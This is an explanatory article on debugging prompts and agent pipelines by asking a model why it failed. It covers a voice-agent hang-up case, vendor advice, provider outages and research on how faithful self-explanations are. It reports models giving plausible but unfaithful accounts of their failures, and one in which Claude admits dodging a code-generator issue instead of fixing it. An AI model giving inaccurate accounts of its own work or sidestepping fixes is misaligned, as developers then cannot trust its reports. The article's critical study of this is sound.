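# Debugging prompts and pipelines by asking the model why it failed

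## What do developers do when they ask a model why it failed?

A language model is a program that takes in text and writes text in response. Software companies build products such as chatbots, telephone assistants and coding tools on these models by writing instructions in ordinary language, called a prompt, which the model receives along with the user's words. When the product does something wrong, a developer has to decide what to change. Some developers start by asking the model a question such as "Why did you do that?" and then edit the prompt, the tests or the surrounding software to match the answer. Such an answer is called a self-explanation, meaning a model's account, given when asked, of why it produced an earlier output.

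Developers ask the model partly because they have few other tools. In ordinary software, a programmer can set a breakpoint, which pauses the program at a chosen line and shows its state. Liang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Prompts Are Programs Too!*, interviewed 20 developers who build prompts into software, and one complained that prompts have no equivalent. Five developers, including that one, had the model write out its reasoning to gain some confidence about what might fix the error. Six described trying random changes until the fault went away. Eight said their changes did not always fix the error.

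There are few figures on how often developers ask a model why it failed. In *Understanding Developer Information Needs for Software with Embedded Natural Language Prompts*, Liang, Yang and colleagues (2025) surveyed 50 developers, most of them in July 2025. Twenty-four percent said they always or often debug through a model's explanations, and 31 percent said they rarely or never do. Sixty-three percent said they always or often debug by reading the prompt itself. The figures for explanations cover developers who read a model's reasoning text, which it writes before answering, as well as those who ask after a failure. The respondents came from the researchers' own networks and from a panel of people who already used AI tools or were building AI features. For both reasons, 24 percent is a loose estimate, and it is probably out of date because OpenAI released GPT-5 and published advice on questioning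 it after the survey.

### A voice agent that hung up on its callers

In *Just ask the model why*, Lai describes one such debugging session from start to finish. Lai works on a voice agent at HOAi that answers the phone for managers of homeowners' associations. An agent is a model that can use software tools as well as write replies. This one could look up a caller's address, and it could hang up with a tool named endCall. It had begun to hang up too early. A caller would give an address, the agent would look it up and ask "What can I help you with today?", and the caller would say "Thank you." The agent would then wish the caller a great day and end the call.

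In a telephone conversation of this kind, the scaffold sends the model a new request at each turn. The scaffold is the software around the model that builds its input, runs its tools and controls when the model runs. All the text the model receives for one request is its context. Here the context held the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions, placed ahead of the conversation), the conversation so far and the tool definitions. HOAi also stores a trace of each call, which records the messages, tool calls and tool results, along with any reasoning text that the system saves.

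Lai read the trace to find the turn where the model called endCall. Researchers call this failure attribution, which means identifying the agent and the step that caused a run to fail. Lai then copied the whole request for that turn into OpenAI's playground, a web page for sending requests to a model by hand, and chose the same model and settings as in the live product, gpt-5.4 with reasoning switched off. The model failed the same way again, writing a goodbye to the caller, Dana, and calling endCall at the same time.

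Lai then asked the model, "Why did you end the call?" It answered that it had taken "Thank you" to mean the caller was finished, and that its instructions included a rule to end the call when a caller says thanks. It added that the caller's reason for calling was still unresolved, and that it should have asked something like "What can I help you with today?", which the agent had just asked. Lai next asked what to change in the prompt. The model picked out one sentence, which told the agent to close the call after a goodbye, after a "that's all", or once the caller "thanks you and has no more questions". Lai added a rule that "thank you" alone does not mean the call is over, and that the agent must not hang up unless the caller clearly indicates being finished. On the next run of the same request, the agent stayed on the line and asked whether the caller's question had been resolved.

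Lai concludes that a model asked about its mistake "usually knows" the reason. HOAi has since saved the routine as instructions for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, so anyone on the team can get a diagnosis without doing the steps by hand.

The session gave Lai a reproduced failure, a suspect sentence and a changed output, which is more than many developers collect before they edit a prompt. It is still weak evidence for the general lesson, because model output is usually partly random, and the same context can give a hang-up on one run and a sensible reply on the next. Lai reports one run in the playground before the edit and one after it. If the old prompt led to a hang-up on a share p of runs and the edit did nothing, the chance of seeing a failure followed by a success would be p(1 − p), which reaches 25 percent when p is one half. The new rule forbids the hang-up so directly that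 it very likely had some effect, but two runs are too few to measure how large that effect is.

Lai reports no control either. One option is a placebo edit, a prompt change of similar size that does not address the named cause. If adding a paragraph about speaking clearly also stopped the hang-ups, the wording of the rule probably had little to do with it. The post also doesn't describe any other calls. The new rule could easily make the agent stay on the line with callers who have finished and say only "thank you". An evaluation, or eval, is a set of test inputs with a way of scoring the outputs, and it would catch this problem. It works best on held-out cases, which are test inputs the developer did not use to find or write the fix.

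The new reply is also flawed, though Lai calls it the right behavior. The caller had not yet asked a question, so there was nothing to resolve. The edit removed the symptom, but the agent still misjudged what stage the conversation had reached.

### Three claims that arrive together

A story like this one can lead readers to accept three claims together, though each needs its own evidence: that the explanation is true, that the fix works, and that the fix works because the explanation is true.

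An explanation is faithful when it names what produced the output, whether or not it sounds plausible. The HOAi explanation sounds very plausible, but it misstates the rule. The sentence in the system prompt required both thanks and no further questions. Lai notices the discrepancy and supposes that the model did not parse the sentence carefully. That may be right, but the sentence may also have had little to do with the output. People often end conversations with "thank you" and "you're welcome, have a great day", and a model trained on human writing might follow that pattern without a rule.

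An ablation, which removes or replaces one part of a system to see whether the result changes, could distinguish between these two accounts. A developer would delete the words about thanks, leave everything else alone and replay the request many times. If the agent hung up as often as before, those words would be a phantom cause, meaning a cause that an explanation names but whose removal doesn't change the failure rate. The edit that Lai reports doesn't test this because it adds a prohibition instead of deleting the words.

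A developer can test whether the fix works by measuring failure rates over many calls, without any theory of the cause. A good result would only weakly support the explanation. An explicit ban on hanging up after "thank you" should reduce hang-ups whether the model had misread the old sentence or was following the ordinary pattern of polite talk.

A developer who only wants the hang-ups to stop may reasonably not care which account is right. But it matters when the developer applies the explanation to other failures, as Lai does at the end of the post, concluding that when the behavior is wrong, the prompt is wrong. In the 2025 study by Liang and colleagues, one participant had built an agent to play a video game and read its reasoning text to find out why it played badly. Part of the problem was in the participant's own code, which passed the agent a game state that included hidden levels,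 and a better-worded prompt would not have fixed that.

### What the laboratories recommend

The companies that make the models recommend versions of this practice. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.1*, a guide for developers, contains the most detailed version in its discussion of metaprompting, which means using a model to write or revise prompts. Its example is an agent that plans events. In testing, the agent searched for venues when a user had asked only a general question, alternated between writing long essays and refusing to plan without more details, and described a Berlin event in miles and degrees Fahrenheit.

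OpenAI's routine uses two separate calls to the model. In the diagnosis call, the developer pastes in the system prompt and a small batch of logged failures. Each log includes the user's query, the tools that the agent called, its final answer and a signal such as a thumbs-down. The developer asks the model to identify each distinct kind of failure, quote or paraphrase the lines of the system prompt "most likely causing or reinforcing it", and briefly explain how those lines steer the agent. The developer deliberately does not ask for a solution in this call. In the patch call, the developer supplies that analysis and asks for a "surgical revision" that makes small edits, keeps roughly the same length and structure, and includes the reasoning behind each change. The developer then reruns the queries, checks for regressions and repeats the cycle.

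Lai continued the conversation in which the failure had happened, whereas in OpenAI's diagnosis call, a model analyzes the agent's logs as a document. That model doesn't have to be the target model, the one whose prompt the developer is revising, although OpenAI uses GPT-5.1 throughout.

Some findings from a diagnosis call are easy to verify. The example prompt tells the agent never to use the first person singular, then one line later allows it at times. It also asks for answers of three to six sentences in one place and for completeness in another. Any reader can confirm that these lines conflict. It is harder to tell whether a conflict produced a particular bad answer, and the wording of the request adds to the difficulty because it demands responsible lines for every failure and provides no place to report that the prompt contains none. In the Berlin event, for example, OpenAI describes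 the agent as ignoring "unit rules" and offers "unit_mismatch" as a possible label, but the system prompt printed in the guide has no rule about units. A model that follows the request exactly must still name a line. The guide's sample patch addresses length and structure but not units.

OpenAI's *GPT-5 Troubleshooting Guide* suggests that after a disappointing turn, developers ask the model in the same conversation how to improve its own instructions. The sample request, written for slow answers, asks the model to think through its response, search its instructions for anything that might have slowed it down, and write out general changes. OpenAI reports that this request produced some of the fixes in the guide. It also advises developers to generate several responses and look for what they have in common, since some proposals fit only the case at hand, and to build an eval that measures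 whether a change helps. Comparing responses filters out stray suggestions, but it doesn't catch the error when the model names the same wrong cause every time.

*Ask the Model Why It Took So Long* (2025), a post by the coding-agent maker Roo Code, gives a convincing example of this habit. It quotes Brian Fioca, an OpenAI employee, on a session in which GPT-5 searched through every file before it edited any. When he asked why, the model replied that its instructions told it to look at every included file. A developer can confirm in seconds that the instructions contain that line, but would have to run the agent again without it to find out whether the agent would have been faster.

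Anthropic gives similar advice more briefly. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) introduces skills, folders of instructions and scripts that an agent loads when a task calls for them. If Claude goes off track while using one, the developer should ask it to "self-reflect on what went wrong". The stated purpose is to discover what context Claude needs instead of trying to anticipate it. The same list of guidelines opens with evaluation on representative tasks and tells developers to watch how Claude uses a skill in practice. (Anthropic has also had an agent try out tools and rewrite their descriptions.)

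The laboratories seldom recommend asking the model why it failed without also using other methods. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building with GPT-5* tells developers to start by running their existing prompts against their evals, and to change one variable at a time, before it discusses metaprompting. In *A practical guide to building with AI*, also published by OpenAI, Bush writes that careful prompt tuning, combined with evals and metaprompting, quickly resolves most of the problems that recur among the hundreds of startups the company has worked with. This claim comes from the company that sells the model, and it doesn't separate the effect of the model's own diagnosis from that of the other methods.

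### Advice to look elsewhere

OpenAI's *Building resilient prompts using an evaluation flywheel* (2025) also begins with a person reading outputs, and calls manual analysis the most effective way to diagnose problems. The developer reads about 50 failing traces, writes a short description of each error, and sorts the descriptions into groups. For an assistant that answers questions about renting apartments, one group might be errors in scheduling tours and another errors in formatting. Counting the errors in each group shows where most of the failures lie. The developer then builds automatic graders, some of which are judges (models that grade another model's outputs), and checks the judges against a human expert. The developer changes the prompt only after that, either by hand or with a prompt optimizer, a program in which a model reads failures, writes a diagnosis and rewrites the prompt,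 usually over several rounds.

At HOAi, reading 50 bad calls would have shown whether early hang-ups were the main problem or one of many, and it would have supplied test calls for the new rule. It would not have identified the cause, because a label such as "failed to cancel the original appointment when rescheduling" records only what went wrong. Hand annotation therefore replaces the model's judgment about which failures matter, but somebody still has to propose why they happen, and the model's self-explanation can be one source of guesses.

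Other writers object to the self-explanation itself. tianpan.co's *LLM Self-Debugging* (2026) warns that an agent can fluently name a root cause and send a developer to spend forty minutes on the wrong problem, though the example is illustrative rather than measured. *AI chatbots don't know why they did it*, a LessWrong post, says people naturally ask a chatbot to explain its answers because talking to it feels like talking to a person, but that this doesn't work as they would expect. *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* makes the most sweeping objection, arguing that a model's self-explanations are not really explanations because they do not accurately reflect the mechanical process behind the output. It proposes calling them "exoplanations" to stress that they come from outside that process, but grants them some value in prompting critical thinking.

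This last objection is strong if an explanation has to report the model's internal computation. But a developer in Lai's position only needs to know which part of the context would have changed the outcome if it had been different. A model might find that part by reading the prompt, as a careful colleague would, without any record of how it produced the earlier reply. Experiments are needed to measure how often it succeeds. An argument about mechanism can't settle that, and neither can the laboratories' checks, because rerunning queries and building evals only test whether the fix works.

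The same doubt applies when the output in question is a grade. A developer who disagrees with a judge model's verdict may ask it to justify the verdict. *Towards a Reliable and Practical Eval Pipeline* (2026) advises against relying on the answer, because models tend to give plausible explanations rather than faithful ones. It recommends having the model answer a checklist of specific questions instead, then using a small statistical model to combine the answers into a grade. A standard technique called SHAP can then calculate how much each answer affected the grade, and the calculation is exact for a common family of statistical models built from decision trees. This shows the developer which answers most affected the grade, but not why the language model gave them.

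## Which causes of a failure can the model see?

When a developer asks "Why did you do that?", the scaffold sends the model a new request, with the faulty reply and the question added to the context. The model processes all of this text and generates an answer as it would any other reply. It has no separate record of the earlier run.

In the earlier run, the model produced its reply one token at a time, where a token is a word or piece of a word. At each step, the model's layers calculate long lists of numbers, called activations, for the tokens in the context, and the last layer gives a probability for every possible next token. The provider's software picks one, usually with some randomness, and adds it to the text, and the process repeats until the reply ends. The scaffold keeps the text, but ordinarily not the activations, the random draws or the probabilities of the tokens that the software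 didn't pick.

In each layer, the model computes two lists of numbers for every token, a key and a value, which later tokens draw on. With prompt caching, providers briefly store the keys and values for the opening part of a conversation so that the next request can reuse them more cheaply. A token's key and value depend only on the model and the text up to that token. If the cache has expired, the server recalculates them from the text and gets the same result, apart from small rounding differences. Caching therefore changes the price and speed of an answer to "why?", but it gives the model no extra information.

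If the model and the context are the same as before, the model repeats much of the original calculation when it reads its old reply, and it can use the results in its answer. But those results are numbers, and only experiments on faithfulness can show whether the model has learned to turn them into true statements about itself.

When a developer asks a model why it failed, the model samples its explanation from a probability distribution that depends on the context of the first request, the reply and the question, but on nothing else about the first run. If two different events lead to the same reply in the same context, the model will offer the same explanations for both, with the same probabilities. For example, a fault on the server might swap one word of the reply, or a developer might type the whole reply by hand and store it as the model's. In either case, the next request is identical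 to the one that would be sent if the model had written that text normally, so the explanation can't reveal the difference.

### How far Sarkar's objection reaches

In *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, Microsoft researcher Advait Sarkar argues that a real explanation of the mechanism behind an output would have to refer to the training data, parameters or activations that produced it. But a model's explanation comes from another run of the model, and if the model can't access this information during that run, the explanation can't reflect it. Asking for the answer and the explanation in a single prompt doesn't help. The request may change the answer, perhaps for the better, but the explanation is still ordinary predicted text.

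His main example is the New York lawyers who filed a brief citing court cases that ChatGPT had invented. One of them had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real. It replied that the case was real and appeared in legal databases such as Westlaw and LexisNexis. The lawyer took the second answer as a check on the first, although both came from the same process and neither involved looking anything up.

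Sarkar's argument refutes the idea that a model has special authority about its own output, but it doesn't show that the model's explanations must be false. He calls it "theoretically impossible" for an explanation to reflect information the model can't access, but the same model recalculates part of that information when it continues an unchanged conversation. A model can also identify the line of a prompt that caused a failure by reading the prompt, without access to the activations.

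Sarkar accepts much of this. He notes that people's explanations of human behavior rarely mention neurons but still work. He writes that useful explanations can be counterfactual, meaning that they describe what would have happened if something had been different.

So a developer should treat the failing model's account as a guess based on the context. If so, OpenAI's separate diagnosis call, in which a model reads the logs as a document, loses very little compared with asking the failing model. How good the guess can be depends on whether the cause is in the context, the model's computation, its training or the software around it.

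### Causes in the context, the computation and the training

The model is most likely to find the cause of a failure when that cause is in its context, because it can read the conflicting rule or the bad tool result. Even then, it can miss how much a line matters. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* gives an example from April 2026. Anthropic had added an instruction to Claude Code's system prompt to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and final responses to 100 words, unless the task required more detail. Combined with other prompt changes, the instruction made Claude worse at coding.

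Claude could have quoted that instruction to anyone who asked. But Anthropic's engineers had also read it, and had tested it for several weeks without seeing a regression. They identified it as a cause only after running ablations on a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3 percent drop. An effect that small is almost impossible to detect from a single failure. If the score had fallen from 60 percent to 57, for instance, the instruction would account for about 3 of every 43 failures, so a developer who asked about one failure would usually be asking about one that the instruction had not caused.

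Missing information is harder for the model to report because it has to notice an absence, though sometimes the software marks the gap. Anthropic's *Context editing* describes a feature that clears the oldest tool results from a long conversation and leaves placeholder text in their place. The server does this just before the prompt reaches Claude, so the developer's own copy of the conversation can still contain the full results. If an agent acts as though it never read a file, the developer may see the file in the trace and suspect the model of carelessness. Claude could give a better explanation if asked, because the placeholder is in its prompt. When a tool result is simply wrong, nothing marks the error, so a model given last year's price by a search tool sees no sign that the price is out of date.

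A failure lies in the model's computation when the context held everything the model needed but the model didn't use it properly. *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026), Claude's own analysis of Claude Code sessions, includes an example. The project's instructions, which were more than 5,000 words long, ruled out abbreviated variable names, but Claude still used names like "buf" and "cnt".

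Claude can see the rule and the violation, and it readily admits the violation, but it can't see why it broke the rule. The other rules may have drawn its attention away from this one. It may have followed a habit from training, since programmers often use "buf". Or it may have written too little reasoning before it edited the file. The analysis attributes the violation to too little reasoning, on the grounds that 2,200 characters leave room to recall the conventions and 500 do not. This may be true, but any of the three causes could have produced the same code.

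Training gives a model tendencies that nothing in its context explains. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* notes that GPT-6.2 Astra writes more concisely by default than earlier models, and advises developers who switch to it to revisit instructions like "be concise". A support assistant's answers might become uselessly short after the switch. If asked why, the model can point to "be concise" in its system prompt, and deleting those words might well help. But the same words had caused no problems for months with the older model. Unlike the developer, the model sees only the current prompt, so it can't tell that the instruction worked before the switch.

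Claude Opus 4.7, by contrast, tended to write more than its predecessor, which is why Anthropic added the word limits. A model can get information about such a habit from documentation in its context. It is unlikely to have that information otherwise, because most of what people write about a model appears after its training.

### Causes in the software around the model

A fault in the developer's scaffold or the provider's servers can spoil a reply without leaving any sign in the text. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three such faults, which overlapped in August and September 2025.

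One was a routing error. On August 5, Anthropic began sending about 0.8 percent of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for a longer context window, and these gave worse responses. A routine change in load balancing on August 29 increased the share, which reached 16 percent in the worst hour. About 30 percent of people who used Claude Code during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. Nothing in the conversation showed Claude which server was running it.

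This fault could easily have misled someone debugging a prompt. The routing was "sticky", meaning that once the wrong server had answered a request, it was likely to answer the follow-ups too. The question "Why did you do that?" would therefore probably have gone to the same wrong server. If the developer then edited the prompt and tried it in a fresh conversation, the request would more likely have gone to a correct server, which would have made both the edit and the explanation behind it seem right.

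Another fault, a misconfiguration on some servers from August 25, occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that didn't belong in the reply. Some people who asked a question in English may have seen a Thai greeting in the middle of the answer, and some code had obvious syntax errors. Looking back at such a reply, Claude could have recognized that the Thai word didn't belong and guessed, as the user could, that there was a technical fault, but it had no way to find the misconfiguration.

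The remaining fault was in the step that picks the next token. To save time, the servers used an approximate method to find the most probable tokens, and a bug in a compiler (the program that turns code into machine instructions) sometimes made the method return completely wrong results. The software could discard the token that the model had computed as most probable, so it makes little sense to ask the model why it chose the token that appeared instead. But neither the developer nor the model could tell from the text that this had happened.

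Anthropic's engineers also misjudged the cause for a while. In December 2024, they noticed that the most probable token sometimes disappeared, and they added a workaround. They later traced the problem to a mismatch in numerical precision, fixed the mismatch and removed the workaround, believing they had dealt with the root cause. But the workaround had also been hiding the compiler bug for months, so removing it exposed the bug.

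The compiler bug was especially hard to reproduce because it came and went depending on which operations ran before and after it, and even on whether debugging tools were on. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. Anthropic's evaluations missed the decline in quality, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. User reports prompted the investigation. If the failure rate jumps while the prompt, model and settings stay the same, the developer has evidence of a fault like this, but the model can't see that evidence.

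### What happens to earlier reasoning text

Unlike activations, reasoning text can be included in a later call. Suppose an agent deletes a file after noting in its reasoning that the file looks like a duplicate. If the note is still in the context when the developer asks about the deletion, the model can repeat it. If the software has removed the note, the model has to infer a plausible reason from the deletion and the rest of the conversation. Removing the note also changes the text before the model's old reply, so the model doesn't repeat the original calculation when it rereads that reply.

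People who are debugging tend to edit an earlier message, hand the conversation to another model, or copy it into a different account. These actions cause the software to remove reasoning text. The table gives the rules for recent models, based on OpenAI's guide and Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* and *Claude Platform release notes* (2026).

| What the developer does before asking why | GPT-6.2 | Claude |
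|---|---|---|
| Edits an earlier part of the conversation | The API drops the reasoning text | The API returns an error, or drops the affected reasoning text if the developer has chosen that option |
| Moves the conversation to another model | The API drops the reasoning text after certain changes, including downgrades | The API drops reasoning text that Fable 5.2 or Mythos 5.2 wrote |
| Sends the conversation from elsewhere | The API drops the reasoning text when the end user or organization changes | The API drops reasoning text from an unlinked account, for Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 |

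Anthropic's rule on edits covers every account that uses Fable 5.2 or Mythos 5.2. For Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, it covers only API accounts created on or after August 31, 2026. Anthropic introduced the rule to stop other companies from training models on Claude's reasoning, which users could get Claude to print by editing the text before a block of reasoning. Claude Code and Anthropic's other apps handle this themselves, so the rule mainly affects developers who build their own scaffolds.

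For someone seeking an explanation, silent removal of reasoning is worse than an error, because an error at least alerts the developer. If a developer rewrites a line of the system prompt in the middle of a GPT-6.2 conversation and then asks why the previous reply went wrong, the model will answer without the reasoning that came before that reply. It will also be working from instructions that did not exist when it wrote the reply. Its answer may read just as smoothly as one based on the full record. It is safer to ask before editing anything, in the original conversation, with the original model and account.

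Whether a Claude model can see its reasoning from earlier turns depends on the model and the developer's settings. Anthropic's *Understanding the context window*, an older page of documentation, describes an API that automatically removed reasoning from previous turns, so the model never saw it again. According to Anthropic's *Context editing*, Opus models from 4.5 onward and Sonnet models from 4.6 onward keep all of it by default, while earlier ones keep only the last turn's. A developer can override either default. Two Claude models asked the same question may therefore differ in whether they use their earlier reasoning to answer it.

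The developer usually can't check what the reasoning contained. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, the Claude API never returns the raw reasoning. It returns an encrypted copy of the full text, along with either a summary written by a different model or an empty field. When the developer sends the encrypted copy back, the server decrypts it for Claude. With many recent models, the field is empty unless the developer asks for the summary. Several of these models may refuse to write out their internal reasoning in the reply, so turning on the summary is a better way to find out what Claude was thinking.

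The trace can therefore contain less than the model had, when the reasoning is hidden from the developer, or more, when the server has cleared text that the developer still stores. The trace can also lack reasoning because none took place. If a developer switches reasoning on or off between a tool call and the tool's result, Anthropic's API disables it for that request, and the only sign is that the response has no reasoning block.

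Lai's session at HOAi avoided all of these difficulties. The agent ran with reasoning switched off, so there was no earlier reasoning text to lose. Agents that reason through long tasks usually face at least some of these problems.

Developers disagree about how much reasoning text helps when it is kept. In a Hacker News discussion below a comment by Boris Cherny (bcherny), who heads Claude Code, one developer said the reasoning had hinted at the root cause of every failure they had seen so far. Another said they had often seen Claude write confused reasoning and then take the correct action. Both accounts are anecdotal, and reasoning text can leave out what led to the answer.

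### A bug report that Claude wrote about Claude

With benvanik's published analysis, we can compare a cause Claude named with the causes the company later found. benvanik had Claude Opus 4.6 study the logs of 6,852 Claude Code sessions from January 30 to April 1, 2026, to show why its work had become worse. TechRadar's *Claude cannot be trusted to perform complex engineering tasks* attributes a GitHub post with matching figures to Stella Laurenzo, a director at the chipmaker AMD.

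The analysis is detailed and useful as a description of symptoms. Claude read 6.6 files per edit until February 12, and 2.0 between March 8 and March 23. The share of edits to files it had not recently read rose from 6.2 percent to 33.7 percent. For sessions where the logs no longer showed its reasoning, Claude estimated the length of the reasoning from the length of the encrypted copy. The two lengths were closely correlated in 7,146 cases where both were available. The estimated median fell from about 2,200 characters in early February to about 720 in late February and about 600 after March 12.

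The analysis was less sound on causes. It opened by claiming that the decline "correlates precisely" with the rollout of thinking redaction, a March change that hid Claude's reasoning from users. It then argued that Anthropic had reduced the reasoning itself and that the redaction concealed this. It also inferred from differences between hours of the day that the company was rationing reasoning according to load.

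bcherny replied that redaction only affected the display and had no effect on how much Claude reasoned. The logs on a user's machine don't contain the reasoning when this setting is on, he wrote, and Claude "may not realize that the thinking is still there". He named two other changes that would have affected the amount of reasoning. On February 9, Opus 4.6 arrived with adaptive thinking, in which the model decides how long to reason. In early March, Claude Code's default effort, a setting that controls how much work the model puts into a response, went from high to medium. Fortune (2026) reported the same two changes.

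The analysis contained evidence against its own headline. Reads per edit had already fallen to 2.8 in the week of February 16, before the first hidden reasoning appeared in the logs on March 5. Anthropic also lowered the default effort at almost the same time as it rolled out the redaction, so the timing alone couldn't show which change caused the drop. Cherny named a setting that restores the reasoning summaries, so a user could have run an ablation by doing similar tasks with and without it and comparing the reads per edit. If the number had stayed the same, redaction would not have been the cause.

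benvanik's own work had changed too. In February there were one to three sessions running at a time, and in early March there were five to ten or more, spread over ten projects. The analysis acknowledges this growth but still attributes much of the extra cost to the decline in quality. One of its most striking figures is also hard to interpret. A script for catching phrases such as "should I continue?" fired 173 times after March 8 and never before. But benvanik built the script in response to those phrases, and if it wasn't running earlier, the zero tells us nothing.

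Anthropic's postmortem, published later in April, attributed the complaints to the lower default effort from March 4, a bug that shipped on March 26 and the word limits from April 16. The word limits came after benvanik's data ended. The lower effort fits the claim that Claude was reasoning less, at least for sessions that kept the default, but it can't explain the February decline, which began earlier. Adaptive thinking might explain that decline, but Anthropic did not list it as a cause, so the explanation is still uncertain. The postmortem also does not list rationing by load as a cause.

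Claude Code normally keeps Claude's reasoning in the conversation so that Claude can later see why it made its edits and tool calls. Anthropic wanted to make it cheaper to resume a session that had been idle for more than an hour. By then the cache would have expired and the server would have to process the whole conversation again, so Claude Code was supposed to clear the old reasoning once to shorten it. Because of a bug, it cleared the reasoning on every turn for the rest of the session and kept only the most recent block. If the user sent a message while Claude was using a tool, even the current turn's reasoning disappeared. Claude kept working with less and less of its earlier reasoning, and users complained that it was forgetful, repeated itself and chose odd tools.

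When a user in one of these sessions asked Claude "Why did you do that?", Claude could see the edit but not the reasoning that had led to it, because the bug had removed that reasoning. The analysis of the session logs didn't reveal the bug either, and was unlikely to, because the API discarded the reasoning after the request had left the user's machine and only the last week of the logs overlapped with the bug. User interruptions rose from 5.9 to 11.4 per thousand tool calls in the last stretch of the data. The bug may have contributed to this, but nobody has separated its effect from that of other factors.

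The logs also contain explanations that Claude gave at the time. After one correction, it wrote that it had been "trying to dodge a code generator issue instead of fixing it". The analysis treats such admissions as a sign that Claude recognized its poor work, and reports that they rose from 0.1 to 0.5 per thousand tool calls. But Claude made them after the user had pointed out the mistake, and interruptions rose more than twelvefold over the same period. More corrections would produce more admissions even if Claude had no insight into its mistakes. In a closing note, Claude wrote, "I cannot tell from the inside whether I am thinking deeply or not." That sentence is also generated text and is no more reliable as testimony than the rest, but it fits what is known about how the model works.

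Anthropic's staff needed more than a week to find the bug. It had passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of tests, and it affected only sessions that had been idle. Two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. One of them changed how Claude Code displayed reasoning and suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions.

After the engineers had found the bug, they ran Anthropic's automated code reviewer on the code changes that had introduced it. Opus 4.7 found the bug when the engineers gave it the repositories needed for complete context, but Opus 4.6 did not. The engineers already knew which changes to check, which made the task much easier than the original search. Still, Opus 4.7 identified the cause because the faulty code was in its context, whereas Claude could not see that code in any of the affected sessions.

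## How often does an explanation name what drove the output?

A developer who asks a model why it failed usually wants to know what to change. An explanation is useful if it predicts which change to the input would change the output, and faithful by this standard if making that change has the predicted effect. The developer can test this with an ablation, without access to the model's original computation.

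Researchers have mostly run such tests on outputs in general, rarely on failures, and the results depend heavily on what they ask the model for. Models are poor at specifying exactly how much the input would have to change to alter the output. They are better at identifying roughly which parts of the input mattered, but another model that reads the same text is often nearly as good at this.

### A function with misleading names

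*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from programming. Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, had to explain a script containing the function randomNum(max, min). The function multiplies a random number between 0 and 1 by max, rounds down and adds min. With max set to 10 and min to 2, the multiplication and rounding give a whole number from 0 to 9, so the result lies between 2 and 11. Gemma gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 responses, often 2 to 9.

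One explanation is that the names "max" and "min" misled the model. If so, renaming them should remove most of the errors; otherwise, the error rate should stay near 87 percent. When the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", Gemma made the mistake in 1 of 30 responses, a drop of 83 percentage points, which is far too large to be due to chance.

A single successful prediction doesn't confirm an explanation, because other explanations can make the same prediction. Gemma might react to the particular words "max" and "min", or to any names that suggest a range. Both explanations predict that "a" and "b" would suppress the error, but only the first predicts that "upper" and "lower" would too. "Upper" and "lower" also triggered the error, while "multiplier" and "offset" suppressed it, which favors the second explanation.

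Claude Opus 4.6, not Gemma, wrote this explanation after running the experiments. A developer who only asks the model why it failed is hoping to get the same result without experiments.

### Asking what would have reversed the answer

In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025), Mayne, Kearns and colleagues had seven models explain their predictions by naming a change that would have reversed them. For example, a model that rates a patient with a blood pressure of 135 as high risk might say it would have predicted low risk at 110. Researchers call this a self-generated counterfactual.

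To check such claims, the researchers needed to know how each model would answer every possible input, so they built three small datasets. In the income dataset, the model predicted from a person's age and education whether they earned more than $50,000. It made a prediction for each of the 1,920 possible combinations of 80 ages and 24 levels of education. These predictions revealed the model's decision boundary, which separated the people it placed above $50,000 from those it placed below. The other two datasets covered 1,600 houses, described by floor area, bedrooms, bathrooms and floors, and 1,936 heart patients.

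A counterfactual was valid if the model reversed its prediction when it saw the revised input in a new conversation. The researchers also measured how far each valid counterfactual overshot the boundary:

excess distance = d(original, proposed) − d(original, nearest input that reverses the prediction)

Here d is Gower's distance, which averages the change in each feature as a share of that feature's range. The houses had one to five bedrooms, so adding one bedroom changes one of the four features by a quarter of its range, which gives a distance of 0.0625. If one more bedroom would move the predicted price across the threshold and the model instead proposes a much larger house, its answer is valid but reveals little about where the threshold is.

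Models often proposed larger changes than necessary. When asked for a change without being told how large it should be, OpenAI's o3 gave valid answers every time, but its average excess distance was 0.16 for income, 0.42 for houses and 0.50 for heart disease. When asked what would raise a house's predicted price above $1.5 million, o3 chose the largest house in the dataset (10,000 square feet, five bedrooms, four bathrooms and four floors) 46 percent of the time. Across all models and datasets, only 2.9 percent of the answers were the smallest change that would have worked.

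The researchers then asked for the smallest possible change and explained how they would measure it. The models now changed the inputs too little, and the average share of valid answers on the income dataset fell from 97 percent to 36 percent. About 40 percent of o3's answers were valid, and these overshot by only 0.01 to 0.02 on average. That precision is partly a selection effect, because a small change crosses the boundary only when the original input was already close to it. No model found the smallest change more than 32 percent of the time on any dataset.

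Mayne and colleagues tested several possible explanations for the failures. In all 1,000 trials, o3 picked the closest of four inputs, which suggests it could calculate the distances. To check whether a moving decision boundary was responsible, the researchers reworded the income task 50 times for Llama 3.3 70B. Of the counterfactuals that had failed, 91 percent still failed under every wording.

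A better explanation is that the models revised the inputs without predicting their own answers to them. In 30 reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1 70B, the researchers found no explicit attempt to predict the model's answer to the revised input. The model often wrote as though the decision boundary belonged to another system. When the researchers told it to predict its own answers, the share of valid counterfactuals rose only from 21 to 23 percent.

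A developer faces a similar trade-off with prompt edits. If the model proposes rewriting the whole system prompt, the failure may well stop, but the developer won't learn which line caused it. A small edit would reveal more if it worked, but this study suggests that models misjudge how small an edit can be. The evidence is indirect because the study concerned predictions in general rather than failures, and newer models have replaced the ones it tested. Its task was also harder, because locating an exact threshold takes more precision than finding a suspect line, which is usually all a developer needs.

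### Asking which parts mattered most

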